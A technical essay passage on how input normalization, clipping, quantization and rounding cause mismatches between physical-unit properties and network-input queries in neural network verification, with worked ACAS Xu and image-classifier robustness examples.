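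This makes the mistake difficult to notice on a benchmark with known answers. But a retrained network that gave clear-of-conflict a score of 2,000 somewhere in the region would violate property 1 and still pass the mistaken check, because its raw output there would be only 5.33.

The opposite mistake is to use the converted bound of 3.9911 on a network that returns actual scores, which makes the requirement much too strict. A counterexample with a score of 900, for example, is spurious. Scores in MathWorks' copies have the opposite sign, so an unchanged "at most 1500" would require the original score to be at least −1500, which is a different property.

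### Scaling that MATLAB adds by default

MATLAB can produce two copies of a network that expect inputs in different units from a single training run. MathWorks' *Choose Neural Network Input-Output Processing Functions* explains that most toolbox functions that create multilayer networks, including feedforwardnet, attach preprocessing automatically. One default, mapminmax, rescales every input to lie between −1 and 1, and does the same to the target values during training. Another, removeconstantrows, drops inputs that never vary. These steps become part of the network object and run whenever someone uses it.

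This design is sensible for ordinary use because nobody can forget the rescaling, but it can cause errors in verification. The network object takes physical inputs, while its stored weights expect rescaled ones. If a user exports only the weights and biases to a verifier and keeps the property in physical units, the normalization is omitted. Exporting the complete object and converting the bounds by hand applies it twice. If removeconstantrows dropped an input, the exported weights also have fewer columns than the data has inputs, and X_2 may no longer be the third physical quantity.

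Users can overlook scaling that a toolbox applies by default. In MATLAB Central's *How Does Matlab Neural Network Toolbox Preprocess Data?* (2016), a user trained a network with two hidden neurons and tried to reproduce its output from the stored weights, but the results did not match. Greg Heath replied that the user had forgotten the default input and target normalization.

Only the output normalization mattered in this question. The user's inputs already ran from −1 to 1, so mapminmax left them unchanged. The targets followed 3·tanh(x) − 2 (reading one misspelled function name as tanh) and ran from about −4.28 to 0.28, so the output normalization constants were a mean of −2 and a range of about 2.28. If the user had given the exported weights to a verifier with the requirement "output at most 0", the verifier would have checked "output at most −2" and could have returned spurious counterexamples.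 The user's formula also contains a separate error, because it subtracts the biases where the network adds them.

Double scaling can also arise before training. A developer might use the ACAS Xu constants to rescale the ownship's speed to between −0.5 and 0.5, then train with the default settings, which apply mapminmax. If the training data cover all permitted speeds, mapminmax stretches the values to between −1 and 1. Together, the two steps are equivalent to normalizing with a range of 550 instead of 1,100. The network works normally because the same steps are applied in training and use. But if somebody exports its weights and checks property 3 with the usual bounds of 0.3 to 0.5, k is one half, and the query covers speeds of 815 to 925 feet per second instead of the intended 980 to 1,200. It therefore checks none of the intended speeds, even though every value in it looks reasonable.

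### The ownship's speed in the Vehicle tutorial

One of the few published examples comes from *The Vehicle Tutorial* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2023), which teaches Vehicle, the specification compiler that accepts properties in physical units. In the version on Vehicle's website in September 2025, the chapter on ACAS Xu includes the normalization map explicitly in the specification.

The code stores the minimum, maximum and mean of each input in separate arrays. It subtracts the mean from the input and divides by the difference between the maximum and the minimum. For the distance, the two angles and the intruder's speed, this divisor matches the published range, apart from a slightly rounded π. For the ownship's speed, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1,200, so the code divides by 1,200. The published range is 1,100 because the permitted speeds start at 100. The mean in the tutorial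 is still 650, which is halfway between 100 and 1,200.

The error probably comes from using the same two arrays both to normalize inputs and to define which inputs are valid. No pair of numbers can do both correctly for the distance, because the permitted distances span 60,760 feet but the normalization divides by 60,261. The tutorial sets the maximum to 60,261, which gets the scaling right but excludes the last 499 feet of permitted distances.

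If the network in acasXu_1_7.onnx was trained with a range of 1,200, the specification is correct. But it seems much more likely to be the standard rescaled network, because all the other scaling constants are the published ones. The calculation below assumes that it is, and does not appear in the tutorial or any other source.

The means agree, so p is 650, and k is 1,100/1,200, or about 0.917. The verifier then checks Property 3 over speeds of 952.5 to 1,154.2 feet per second instead of 980 to 1,200. A proof would not cover the top 46 feet per second of the intended range, and a counterexample could come from the 27.5 feet per second below it.

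The tutorial's own counterexample does. When the tutorial runs property 3 through the verifier Marabou, the result is that the property fails, with a counterexample whose ownship speed is given as 980. The network input was therefore 330/1,200 = 0.275, and in the running system 0.275 stands for 952.5 feet per second. Property 3 requires at least 980, so this encounter lies outside it. (The reported heading, 3.0999973, is also slightly below the required 3.10, but that looks like rounding.)

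The verdict is still correct. Judging by its file name, the network appears to be one of the three that Katz and colleagues left out when they tested property 3, and MathWorks found violations in all three using bounds in feet. Real counterexamples therefore exist, but the one the tutorial printed is not a real counterexample.

The error would matter more in the exercises. They ask the reader to write property 1 in Vehicle, and then all ten properties in one file. A reader who reuses the tutorial's constants on the standard networks would check these speeds:

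| Property | Intended ownship speed (ft/s) | Speed actually checked (ft/s) | Share of intended speeds covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1,145 to 1,200 | 1,103.8 to 1,154.2 | 17% |
| 3 | 980 to 1,200 | 952.5 to 1,154.2 | 79% |
| 4 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 970.8 to 1,154.2 | 77% |
| 5 | 100 to 400 | 145.8 to 420.8 | 85% |
| 6 and 7 | 100 to 1,200 | 145.8 to 1,154.2 | 92% |
| 8 | 600 to 1,200 | 604.2 to 1,154.2 | 92% |
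| 9 | 100 to 150 | 145.8 to 191.7 | 8% |
| 10 | 900 to 1,200 | 879.2 to 1,154.2 | 85% |

The same 9% error in the range removes a twelfth of the speeds from property 7 and eleven twelfths from property 9. The speed bands of properties 6, 7 and 8 include the mean, so they shrink, and any counterexample would at least have a valid ownship speed. Properties 1, 2 and 9 have narrow bands far from the mean, so a proof of any of them would leave most of the intended speeds unchecked. Other tools have already proved properties 1 and 9 for the full range of speeds, so comparing a new proof with the known results wouldn't reveal the mistake here either.

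A second discrepancy is in the specification's comments, which label distances as metres and speeds as metres per second, whereas Katz and colleagues give feet and feet per second. This does not affect property 3, because the compiler ignores comments and the thresholds are the published numbers of feet. However, it could mislead someone writing a new property. If they enter 500 and mean metres, they will get a check at 500 feet, which is about 152 metres. In the formula, this error has k = 0.3048 and p = 0, so every distance threshold is less than a third of the intended value. The maximum speed of 1,200 hints that the labels are wrong, because in metres per second it would be nearly 2,700 miles per hour.

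### Property 6 and distances beyond the input range

An input region can also be questionable even when every normalization constant is right. In property 6, for instance, the distances go up to 62,000 feet, above the permitted maximum of 60,760. Katz and colleagues use 60,760 as the upper bound in properties 7, 8 and 10 and do not explain the larger number in property 6.

The normalization map can be applied to the extra distances, but the network was not designed for them. According to Sheikhi and Bak, the system recommends clear-of-conflict beyond 60,760 feet anyway. A counterexample at 61,500 feet would violate the published property, so it would not be spurious in the sense used above. However, it would be very weak evidence about safety, since the system would not use the network's advice at that distance.

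The extra 1,240 feet did no harm in this case. Katz and colleagues proved property 6, and MathWorks proved it again with the 62,000-foot bound, so the network gives the right advice even in the extra strip, where it isn't needed. If the verifier had returned a counterexample, someone would have had to check its distance before treating it as a fault.

A property can also lose part of its distance range by accident. If a reader of the Vehicle tutorial states property 6 and adds the tutorial's test for valid inputs, the property covers distances only up to 60,261 feet. The proof would then omit the last 1,739 feet of the published range, including 499 feet in which the system is active.

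### Why few cases are on record

Few normalization errors in verification are publicly documented. The CAISAR constant is off by an inch, the forum question was not about verification, and the Vehicle example depends on an assumption about the network. None of the three is known to have produced a wrong verdict. This record is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because the usual checks on a verifier would not detect them.

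Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that developers commonly normalize inputs at runtime, outside the network. Someone who receives only the network and the property file therefore has nothing to check the property's constants against.

The yearly competition doesn't fill this gap, although its checks have become stricter. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organizers test a counterexample by running its input through the ONNX network and comparing the input and the resulting output with the VNN-LIB file. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the file's constraints with no tolerance. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one.

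These rules are good at exposing a verifier that answers a query incorrectly, but they don't check whether the query itself is correct. ACAS Xu was still among the benchmarks in 2026. CAISAR correctly lists the converted bound for the ownship's speed in property 3 as 0.3. If the benchmark had used a divisor of 1,200 instead of 1,100, the bound would have been 0.275. Every tool would have read that value, and the organizers would have accepted a counterexample at 952.5 feet per second as valid, even though the property covers only speeds of at least 980.

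## Robustness radii when inputs are rescaled

The ACAS Xu properties limit each quantity separately, in feet, radians or feet per second. Most verification research deals with a more compact kind of property, local robustness, which uses one number for all inputs. As Alberti and colleagues define it, a network f is locally robust at an input x₀ with radius ε if

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε  implies  f(x) = f(x₀)

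for every x. For a classifier, f(x) is the class that the network chooses. The bars stand for a norm, which combines the changes in all coordinates into one distance. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the two usual choices: the max norm, which is the largest change in any coordinate, and the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The definition doesn't specify the space that x₀ belongs to, and ε has no meaning without it. DNNV's template for local robustness takes ε as a bare parameter with a default of 1.0. That default lets each pixel of an image change by one brightness level if pixel values range from 0 to 255, but it covers every possible image if they range from 0 to 1. For an ACAS Xu encounter in physical units, it would allow changes of one foot in distance, 57 degrees in angle and one foot per second in speed.

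*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines ε on the neural network's input and gives sensor noise as one reason to want robustness. Sensor noise arises in physical units, so if software rescales the inputs before they reach the network, ε and the noise are on different scales.

### One radius for five quantities

Suppose someone proves that an ACAS Xu network is robust in the max norm with ε = 0.01, measured on the network inputs. The mean cancels when one normalized value is subtracted from another, so a change of ε in a network input is a change of r·ε in the physical input, where r is the range:

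| Input | Range r | Change allowed by ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60,261 ft | ±603 ft |
| Angle θ | 2π rad | ±3.6 degrees |
| Heading ψ | 2π rad | ±3.6 degrees |
| Ownship speed | 1,100 ft/s | ±11 ft/s |
| Intruder speed | 1,200 ft/s | ±12 ft/s |

The max norm allows all five changes at once, but no obvious requirement would group them. A sensor specification would give a separate error for each quantity, whereas the relative sizes of these changes come from the ranges used in training. If the developers retrained the network with twice the distance range, the same ε would allow a change of 1,205 feet, even though no sensor had become less accurate. The 603-foot change is also more than a third of a 1,650-foot separation but only about 1% of a 50,000-foot one.

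The network's developers also treated the five inputs differently. *DeepSafe* (2017) grouped known inputs into clusters with the same advisory and used Reluplex to check whether the network gave that advisory throughout each cluster, with one radius for all five inputs. It found apparent errors in six of the 40 densest clusters. The researchers asked the developers which of these were real errors. The developers wanted the heading and both speeds to match those of nearby correctly classified inputs, so they seem to have regarded a change in speed as a different encounter rather than a small perturbation.

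Papers don't always state the units of the radii they report. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tests an ACAS Xu network at five points with a radius of 0.018. If the radius applies to the normalized network inputs, it corresponds to 1,085 feet and 6.5 degrees. If it applies to the physical inputs, it corresponds to about a fifth of an inch and one degree. The first reading is more likely, because the slowest check took over ten hours and Reluplex is usually much faster on tiny regions. The paper calls the choice of radius an open problem.

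Current practice for ACAS Xu is sometimes much clearer. MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* places an intruder 15,000 feet directly to the left and varies only the two speeds. When the speeds vary by ±3%, or about 29 and 32 feet per second, the tool proves that the advisory stays "weak right". At ±8%, the default analysis is inconclusive, but a tighter one proves the same result. At ±25%, the advisory can change to clear-of-conflict, for example when the ownship flies at 1,064 feet per second and the intruder at 765. MathWorks considers this change sensible because the intruder is slow.

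A ±3% perturbation corresponds to about ±0.026 on each speed input to the network and zero on the other three inputs. The resulting region and the ε = 0.01 cube each contain encounters that the other lacks, so proving a property on one does not prove it on the other.

A related exercise, MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Using Adaptive Mesh*, doesn't need a robustness radius. It fixes the distance and speeds, lets both angles cover the full circle, and keeps splitting the region until it can prove that the advisory is constant on each piece or the piece reaches a minimum width of 0.01 radians. It proved 99% of the region stable. The rest lies in narrow bands along the boundaries between advisories, where the advisory is expected to change.

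### Cubes, balls and Lipschitz constants

The table is one case of a general rule. In the max norm, the network inputs within ε of a point form a cube with sides of 2ε. The corresponding physical inputs form a box with sides 2εr₁, …, 2εrₙ, which are unequal unless all the ranges are the same. In the Euclidean norm, the condition on the network inputs becomes

((x₁ − x₀₁) / r₁)² + … + ((xₙ − x₀ₙ) / rₙ)² ≤ ε²

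This is an ellipsoid that extends εrᵢ from its centre along input i.

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) certified an ACAS Xu network, trained on synthetic data, with a Euclidean ε of 0.01. This radius is half the smallest distance between differently labelled points, which was about 0.02, and was chosen without reference to sensor accuracy or flight safety. The paper doesn't specify the space in which ε is measured, but the normalized network inputs are the only plausible one, because randomly generated encounters would almost never lie within 0.02 feet of each other. If the normalization used the standard ranges, the distance to the intruder can change by up to 603 feet when nothing else changes. If all five inputs change by the same share of their ranges, the limits are about 270 feet for the distance, 1.6 degrees for the angles and 5 feet per second for the speeds.

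Some verifiers accept only a single radius. For these, a radius of ε / r_min on the network inputs covers a physical ball of radius ε, where r_min is the smallest input range. The region also contains inputs outside the ball, so counterexamples may be spurious.

The same conversion applies to a Lipschitz constant K, an upper bound on how much an output can change per unit of distance between inputs. *Relaxing Local Robustness* uses such constants to certify a prediction without searching the region. If the predicted class's score exceeds another class's score by more than ε·K, where K bounds how fast the difference between the two scores can change, the other class can't score higher within radius ε.

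Normalization divides each physical change by that input's range, so for physical inputs the constant is at most K / r_min. If all the ranges equal r, the best constant is exactly K / r. In that case, converting to physical units multiplies the radius by r and divides the constant by r, so the product ε·K stays the same.

An error occurs when the radius and the constant K are measured in different spaces. Suppose the margin is 0.5, K is 20 per unit of network input, and every pixel is divided by 0.225. For a radius of 2/255 in pixel values, the correct constant is 20 / 0.225, or about 89. The product is 0.70, which exceeds the margin, so the prediction can't be certified. Multiplying the pixel radius by the unconverted constant gives 0.16, which is below the margin, so the prediction appears to be certified.

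For ACAS Xu, a single Lipschitz constant also doesn't show how much the inputs differ in scale. If a raw output can change by at most 1 per unit of network input, the score can change by up to 0.0062 points per foot of distance and up to 59.5 points per radian of angle. Using a single constant in physical units would require deciding how many feet are equivalent to a radian.

### Image channels

Software usually standardizes pixel values before an image classifier receives them, subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For ImageNet, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for pixel values between 0 and 1.

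A common radius is ε = 2/255, which is two brightness levels in an 8-bit image, or 0.0078 on the scale from 0 to 1. After standardization it becomes 0.0342, 0.0350 and 0.0349 in the three channels. If the author instead applies 0.0078 directly to the standardized values, the verifier checks a radius of only 0.0078 × 0.225 ≈ 0.0018 in pixel values, and the reported radius is about 4.4 times the certified one.

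For 8-bit images, this error makes the certificate worthless. A radius of 0.0018 is 0.45 of a brightness level, and a pixel can't change by less than one level, so the region contains no 8-bit image except the original. With these constants, the same is true of any radius up to 4/255 applied after standardization.

The query file makes the error hard to see, because a VNN-LIB query contains a lower and an upper bound for each pixel and ε itself does not appear. The widths of these intervals offer a clue. Standardized ImageNet pixels run from about −2.1 to 2.6, so negative bounds suggest that the network expects standardized values. If the intervals nevertheless have exactly the same width in all three channels, somebody probably applied ε after the standardization. (This test fails if the preprocessing uses one divisor for every channel.)

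Writing ε as a multiple of 1/255 helps because it suggests that the radius is in pixel values. The convention goes back to early work on adversarial examples. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes the reasoning that a change smaller than the precision of an 8-bit pixel should not alter what the image shows. RobustBench, a collection of robust image classifiers, lists one model with 59.53% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

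The documentation of auto_LiRPA, a library that computes provable bounds on a network's outputs, gives a CIFAR-10 verification command with ε = 0.03137254901961, which is 8/255. The Tiny-ImageNet command in auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper* uses 0.003921568627451, or 1/255. Both values clearly come from the pixel scale, but readers would have to check the code to see whether the script divides them by the standard deviations before it builds the region. CIFAR-10 standard deviations are about 0.2, so omitting the division would shrink the radius from eight brightness levels to about 1.6.

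### Noise before or after normalization

Randomized smoothing certifies large image classifiers by adding random noise, and the unit of its radius depends on when the noise enters. The method classifies many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, and returns the most common class. If noisy copies receive that class with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below

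R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. (The method estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.)

The certified radius R is proportional to the noise standard deviation σ and has the same unit. In its main experiments, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* added noise before standardizing the images so that it could report radii in the original image coordinates. If the noise were added after standardizing with a divisor of 0.225, a σ of 0.25 would equal 0.056 in pixel values, and any radius computed from it would also need to be multiplied by 0.225.

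The paper had to reverse the order and preprocess the data first for some comparisons, because the competing networks expected preprocessed data. One set of networks came from Wong and colleagues (2018), who divided every CIFAR-10 channel by 0.225. This made the two methods comparable, but a radius of 1 in that comparison corresponds to 0.225 in the paper's main CIFAR-10 results. The explanation is in an appendix, so a reader who misses it and compares the two sets of results directly could overstate a radius by a factor of 4.4.

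The networks from Wong and colleagues had training radii of 0.157, 0.628 and 2.51. Multiplying these by 0.225 gives almost exactly 9/255, 36/255 and 144/255, so Wong and colleagues probably chose the radii in brightness levels and converted them. Someone who took 0.628 for a pixel radius would read it as 160/255 instead of 36/255.

The paper does warn that some of its CIFAR-10 radii are not comparable with the others, but it attaches the warning to its comparison with networks from Zhang and colleagues (2018), and the warning fits the comparison with Wong and colleagues much better. According to the appendix, the preprocessing for the Zhang networks only subtracted 0.5 from each pixel. Subtracting the same amount from every image leaves the distances between images unchanged, so if the pixels ran from 0 to 1, those radii were already in the original units.

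### Choosing a rescaled radius deliberately

A radius on the network inputs can also be a deliberate choice. Feet and radians have no common unit, so any single norm over the ACAS Xu inputs requires a way to convert between them, and normalization provides one. Dividing by standard deviations also expresses each change relative to how much that input normally varies. Katz and colleagues similarly proposed that automatic methods for choosing the radius take the distribution of the training inputs into account.

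How convincing this is depends on the divisors. For ACAS Xu they are roughly the widths of the permitted ranges, which describe where an intruder could be, not how accurately a sensor measures its position. For ImageNet, the three standard deviations differ by only about 2%, so the weighting has almost no effect and reporting the radius in pixel values would work just as well.

Percentages are easier to read than a bare ε, but their base must also be stated. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) perturbed the distance and the angle θ in ACAS Xu by up to 5% of each input's full span, or about 3,000 feet and 18 degrees. MathWorks' percentages refer to the current value, so 5% for an intruder 15,000 feet away would be 750 feet.

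Readers can interpret a robustness result if the paper gives the norm, the radius, the space in which the radius applies and the divisor for each input. For randomized smoothing, the paper must also specify whether the noise is added before or after normalization. If the network has only a few inputs, the paper can list the physical changes: "max norm, ε = 0.01 on the network inputs, equivalent to ±603 feet, ±3.6 degrees for both angles, and ±11 and ±12 feet per second for the ownship and intruder speeds". An engineer can compare those figures with the sensor specifications without knowing anything about the network.

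## Clipping, quantization and rounding in the preprocessing

The conversions so far have treated normalization as a subtraction and a division, which are exactly invertible. Real preprocessing often includes other steps, such as clipping a value to a permitted range, rounding a sensor reading or replacing a category with a code. After such a step, the network inputs for a box of physical inputs may no longer form a box, and a counterexample may correspond to many physical inputs or to none.

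| Step | A box of physical inputs becomes | Tracing a counterexample back |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to a range | A box | Unique between the limits; at a limit, every value beyond it also fits |
| Quantizing | A finite grid of points | Possible only for grid points, each of which stands for a whole cell of inputs |
| Wrapping angles at π | One box, or several if an angle crosses π | Possible, up to full turns |
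| Taking logarithms | A box, if all values are positive | Possible, by taking exponentials |
| Encoding categories | Isolated points | Possible only for valid codes |
| Normalizing by the input's own statistics | A curved set | Gives a family of inputs, if any |

If the set of preprocessed inputs isn't a box, a verifier can still check a box that contains it, but some counterexamples may then be inputs that the preprocessing never produces.

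### Clipping in the ACAS Xu evaluator

The original ACAS Xu networks come as .nnet files, a text format that stores the weights together with the normalization constants. Besides a mean and a range, each input has a minimum and a maximum. The standard evaluator for these files does clip: it moves any value outside these limits to the nearest limit before rescaling it. For an input with limits lo and hi, the complete map is

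network input = (min(max(x, lo), hi) − m) / r

The upper limit for the distance is 60,760 feet, which normalizes to 0.6799, the largest possible value. Preprocessing clips larger distances to this limit, so intruders at 62,000 and 100,000 feet both produce 0.6799.

If the system clips, a query for property 6 that follows the published range up to 62,000 feet therefore includes values of X_0, from 0.6799 to 0.7004, that never reach the network. Proving the property for these values is harmless, but a counterexample among them is spurious. For example, replaying a counterexample at 61,500 feet through the evaluator gives the scores for 60,760 feet. With clipping, the query that stops at 0.6799 is sufficient, because it also covers the last 1,240 feet of the published range and every greater distance.

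Property 1 has no stated maximum distance. *SpecRepair* (2021) writes its region with the distance running from 55,947.691 feet to infinity, the ownship's speed from 1,145 to infinity and the intruder's speed from minus infinity to 60. The usual query has finite bounds. If the system clips inputs to the permitted ranges, the finite bounds are an exact translation of the unbounded limits on distance and speed. Otherwise, the proof only covers encounters within those ranges.

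The evaluator is research software, so the software on an aircraft may treat out-of-range values differently, for example by rejecting them. Verification tools also differ. In code hosted by Frama-C, a software analysis platform, clipping is an optional setting of min-max normalization, so two pipelines with the same constants can produce different network inputs. Marabou's function for evaluating .nnet networks doesn't normalize inputs unless the user enables normalization.

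Clipping can also hide a sensor fault. If a broken sensor reports a distance of −5 feet or 10 million feet, clipping brings the network input within the verified range, and the network's output would look normal.

### Angles that wrap at π

Clipping an angle greater than π gives the wrong direction. Katz and colleagues define both ACAS Xu angles between −π and π, so software that runs before the evaluator has to wrap them into that range. If a navigation system supplied angles from 0 to 2π instead, an intruder 16 degrees to the right of straight ahead would have θ = 6.0, and the evaluator would clip this to π, which means directly behind.

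Wrapping an angle can split one region into two. Property 6 covers intruders at least 0.7 radians to either side. These angles form a single arc behind the ownship, from 0.7 to 5.58 radians. The cut at π divides this arc, so MathWorks lists two intervals for θ.

The cut also makes property 3 one-sided. Its condition ψ ≥ 3.10 includes intruders up to 2.4 degrees from a head-on course on one side, but an intruder one degree off on the other side has ψ = −3.124 and is excluded. Including both sides would require a second query with X_2 between −0.5 and −0.4934. The published property covers only one side, so the usual query is still a correct translation.

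Headings of π and −π are the same direction, but π normalizes to 0.5 and −π to −0.5, so the network may give them different scores. If the software always writes this heading as −π, a counterexample with X_2 = 0.5 can't occur in the running system.

### Logarithms and categories

Developers often take the logarithm of a quantity that spans several orders of magnitude. The logarithm preserves order, so whoever writes the property can still convert bounds one at a time. For example, a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes 7.3132 to 7.4955. But a fixed change in the logarithm changes the distance by a fixed percentage, so rounding a converted bound to four decimals moves it by up to 0.075 feet at 1,500 feet and up to 2.8 feet at 56,000 feet. A robustness radius of 0.1 in the logarithm lets the distance decrease by up to 9.5% or increase by up to 10.5%.

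Relations between inputs are harder to encode after a log transform. For example, a limit on the sum of two distances, x₁ + x₂ ≤ c, becomes exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) ≤ c, which is no longer linear. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the software must first clip small values or add a constant, and the query has to include the same step.

Categories have no natural order. A common encoding for the previous advisory would use five inputs, set to 1 for the actual advisory and 0 for the others. Letting all five range from 0 to 1 also allows (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), which would mean half clear-of-conflict and half weak left. With five categories, the author can instead run five queries, each with these inputs fixed to one category's encoding.

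ACAS Xu doesn't need to encode the previous advisory as an input because it has separate networks for each one. It also has separate networks for different times until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which quantizes that time. For example, there are networks for 5 and 10 seconds, so a property about an encounter at 7 seconds must be checked on whichever network the software selects.

A separate query for each combination of yes-or-no inputs is impractical when there are many inputs, because 100 of them have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP benchmark, SAT ReLU, that has up to 100 such inputs and lets each vary between 0 and 1. To exclude the meaningless values in between, the network has a second output that is positive whenever any input is neither 0 nor 1, and the query requires this output to be at most zero.

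Boxes match real inputs much less closely for text. Another of the benchmarks, safeNLP, uses a language model to turn each sentence into a vector, then verifies the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the vectors of several rewordings. A proof covers those rewordings, but most points in the box probably correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample the verifier returns may not correspond to any text a user could read.

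The MetaRoom benchmark, which concerns tiny camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre, has a similar problem with images. As the camera moves along one axis, the image's 5,376 pixel values change together along a curve, and the benchmark replaces this curve with a lower and an upper bound for each value. A counterexample can therefore combine pixel values from different camera positions into an image that no single position would produce.

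### Normalizing each input by its own statistics

Some pipelines compute the mean and standard deviation for each image instead of using constants from the training set. A three-pixel image with values 10, 20 and 30 has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 8.16, so the network receives −1.22, 0 and 1.22. An image with values 20, 40 and 60 gives the same network input, so the original brightness and contrast are lost.

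Changing one pixel changes all the network inputs. If the third pixel rises from 30 to 40, the network receives −1.07, −0.27 and 1.34, so the middle value changes even though its pixel didn't. Every vector produced this way has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but almost every point in a box of network inputs violates at least one of these conditions. Tracing a valid counterexample z back to an image requires finding one of the form a·z + b, with a positive a, in the property's region, and there might not be one.

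Layer normalization does the same thing inside a network. The competition's vision transformer benchmark replaces it with batch normalization, which uses fixed constants after training, so each normalization is a simple rescaling again. But the resulting network differs from a standard vision transformer, so a proof about it doesn't carry over to the original design.

### Verifying ACAS Xu with quantized inputs

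Quantizing inputs can make verification much easier if the running system quantizes them too. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding layer in front of an ACAS Xu network so that the network can receive only a finite set of inputs. They could then check a property by running the network on every input in that set.

The grid consists of the points in the lookup table that the network learned from: 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and four for each speed, or 860,672 combinations. Rounding leaves these points unchanged, so the quantized network gives the same scores there as the original and needs no retraining. An input between grid points gets the scores of the nearest one. Jia and Rinard consider this accurate enough because the developers of the ACAS Xu networks had found in simulations that using the nearest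 table entry gave effective advisories.

They couldn't apply the method to the original networks, because the training data and grid aren't public. Instead, they used open-source software to generate similar tables and trained two networks of their own. They tested these on property 9, which usually takes verifiers longest:

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 with 50 neurons each | 7 with 100 neurons each |
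| Same advisory as the lookup table | 96.87% | 98.54% |
| ReluVal (a conventional verifier) | 0.622 s | 171.239 s |
| 60 grid points for property 9 | 0.002 s | 0.002 s |
| All 860,672 grid points | 0.384 s | 0.866 s |

The rounding layer added about 2% to the network's running time. ReluVal used several processor cores, while the enumeration used only one. Jia and Rinard report how long the checks took, but not whether the two networks satisfied the property.

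Enumeration also avoids the gap between real numbers and computer arithmetic. If the check runs on the same implementation as the deployed system, and that implementation is deterministic, the verdict is exact. The deployed system must also contain the same rounding layer. Otherwise, the 60 evaluations leave the points between them unchecked. ReluVal's result applies to the network without this layer, so the two methods' running times are for different guarantees.

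The figure of 60 seems too low. Jia and Rinard's definition requires the check to include the rounded version of every input that the property covers. Property 9 covers θ from −0.4 to −0.14, an interval that contains two grid angles, −0.314 and −0.157. But −0.4 is closer to the next grid angle, −0.471, so rounding it gives the network a value outside the property's bounds. The property also allows two ownship speeds, three intruder speeds and one heading on the grid, so a count of 60 leaves ten combinations of distance and angle. Ten isn't divisible by three, so the count must omit the third angle. Including it raises the count to 90. The omitted strip is only 0.4 degrees wide, and the run over all grid points does evaluate the network at −0.471, but whoever selects the results for property 9 has to include that angle.

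The speeds have a similar gap. Under the paper's rounding formula, an intruder speed of 10 becomes 0, but the lowest speed on the grid is 50. Unless the layer also clips, the network can receive an input that even the full enumeration omits. The paper's table gives distances in metres, while property 9's bounds are in feet. This may be a labelling mistake, like the one in the Vehicle tutorial. If the label is right, the distances checked are 3.28 times the intended ones.

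*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the idea from single advisories to whole encounters. It quantizes the state of the two aircraft instead of the network's inputs, and works backwards from unsafe states to check whether the system can reach them.

### Rounding a bound

Even a plain subtraction and division isn't exact, because most networks run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which can only represent certain numbers. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, or about 0.00000006. For the distance input, this gap corresponds to 0.0036 feet, or about a millimetre.

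Property 1's bound of 0.6 falls between two 32-bit floating-point numbers. The nearest is 0.6000000238, which corresponds to 55,947.6924 feet instead of 55,947.6910. If a verifier works in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds the bound to this number, it excludes the values from 0.6 up to 0.6000000238, but the network can't receive any of them because 32-bit inputs can't represent them.

Rounding can also push a valid input out of the region. Property 3 starts at 1,500 feet, which normalizes to −0.3035311561. For an intruder at exactly 1,500 feet, the network receives the nearest 32-bit number, −0.3035311699, which is slightly below the bound. A proof over the region that starts at −0.3035311561 therefore doesn't strictly cover that encounter, though the difference is only about a hundredth of an inch. An author can avoid this gap by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. A margin of 0.000001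 in network units adds only 0.06 feet at each end.

A verifier that works in 64-bit arithmetic searches many more points than one that works in 32-bit. Frama-C's worked example *acas xu* states property 1 over 64-bit numbers, and there are about 537 million of these for each step between neighbouring 32-bit numbers. A counterexample may therefore be a value that a 32-bit system can't represent, so it is worth rounding it to 32 bits and running the network again.

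### Shortened decimals and shortened π

Shortening decimals introduces larger errors. Rounding a bound to six decimals changes a distance by up to 0.03 feet, and rounding to three changes it by up to 30 feet. This matters most for narrow regions. Property 5 covers headings from −π to −π + 0.005, or −0.5 to −0.4992042 in network units. With three decimals, the upper bound becomes −0.499 and the interval is 26% wider than intended. With two, both bounds become −0.50, leaving a single heading.

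Shortened decimals also explain the odd heading in the counterexample from the Vehicle tutorial. The tutorial prints 3.09999732192, although property 3 requires at least 3.10. Dividing the printed heading by the tutorial's value for 2π gives exactly 0.49338, whereas dividing 3.10 gives 0.4933804. The printed distance of 1,799.988667 feet also corresponds to exactly −0.298553. A program must have shortened the network inputs to six decimals before converting them back, which left the distance just inside its bound and the heading just outside. Ordinary 32-bit rounding is too small to explain this, because the heading is off by about 14 times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers.

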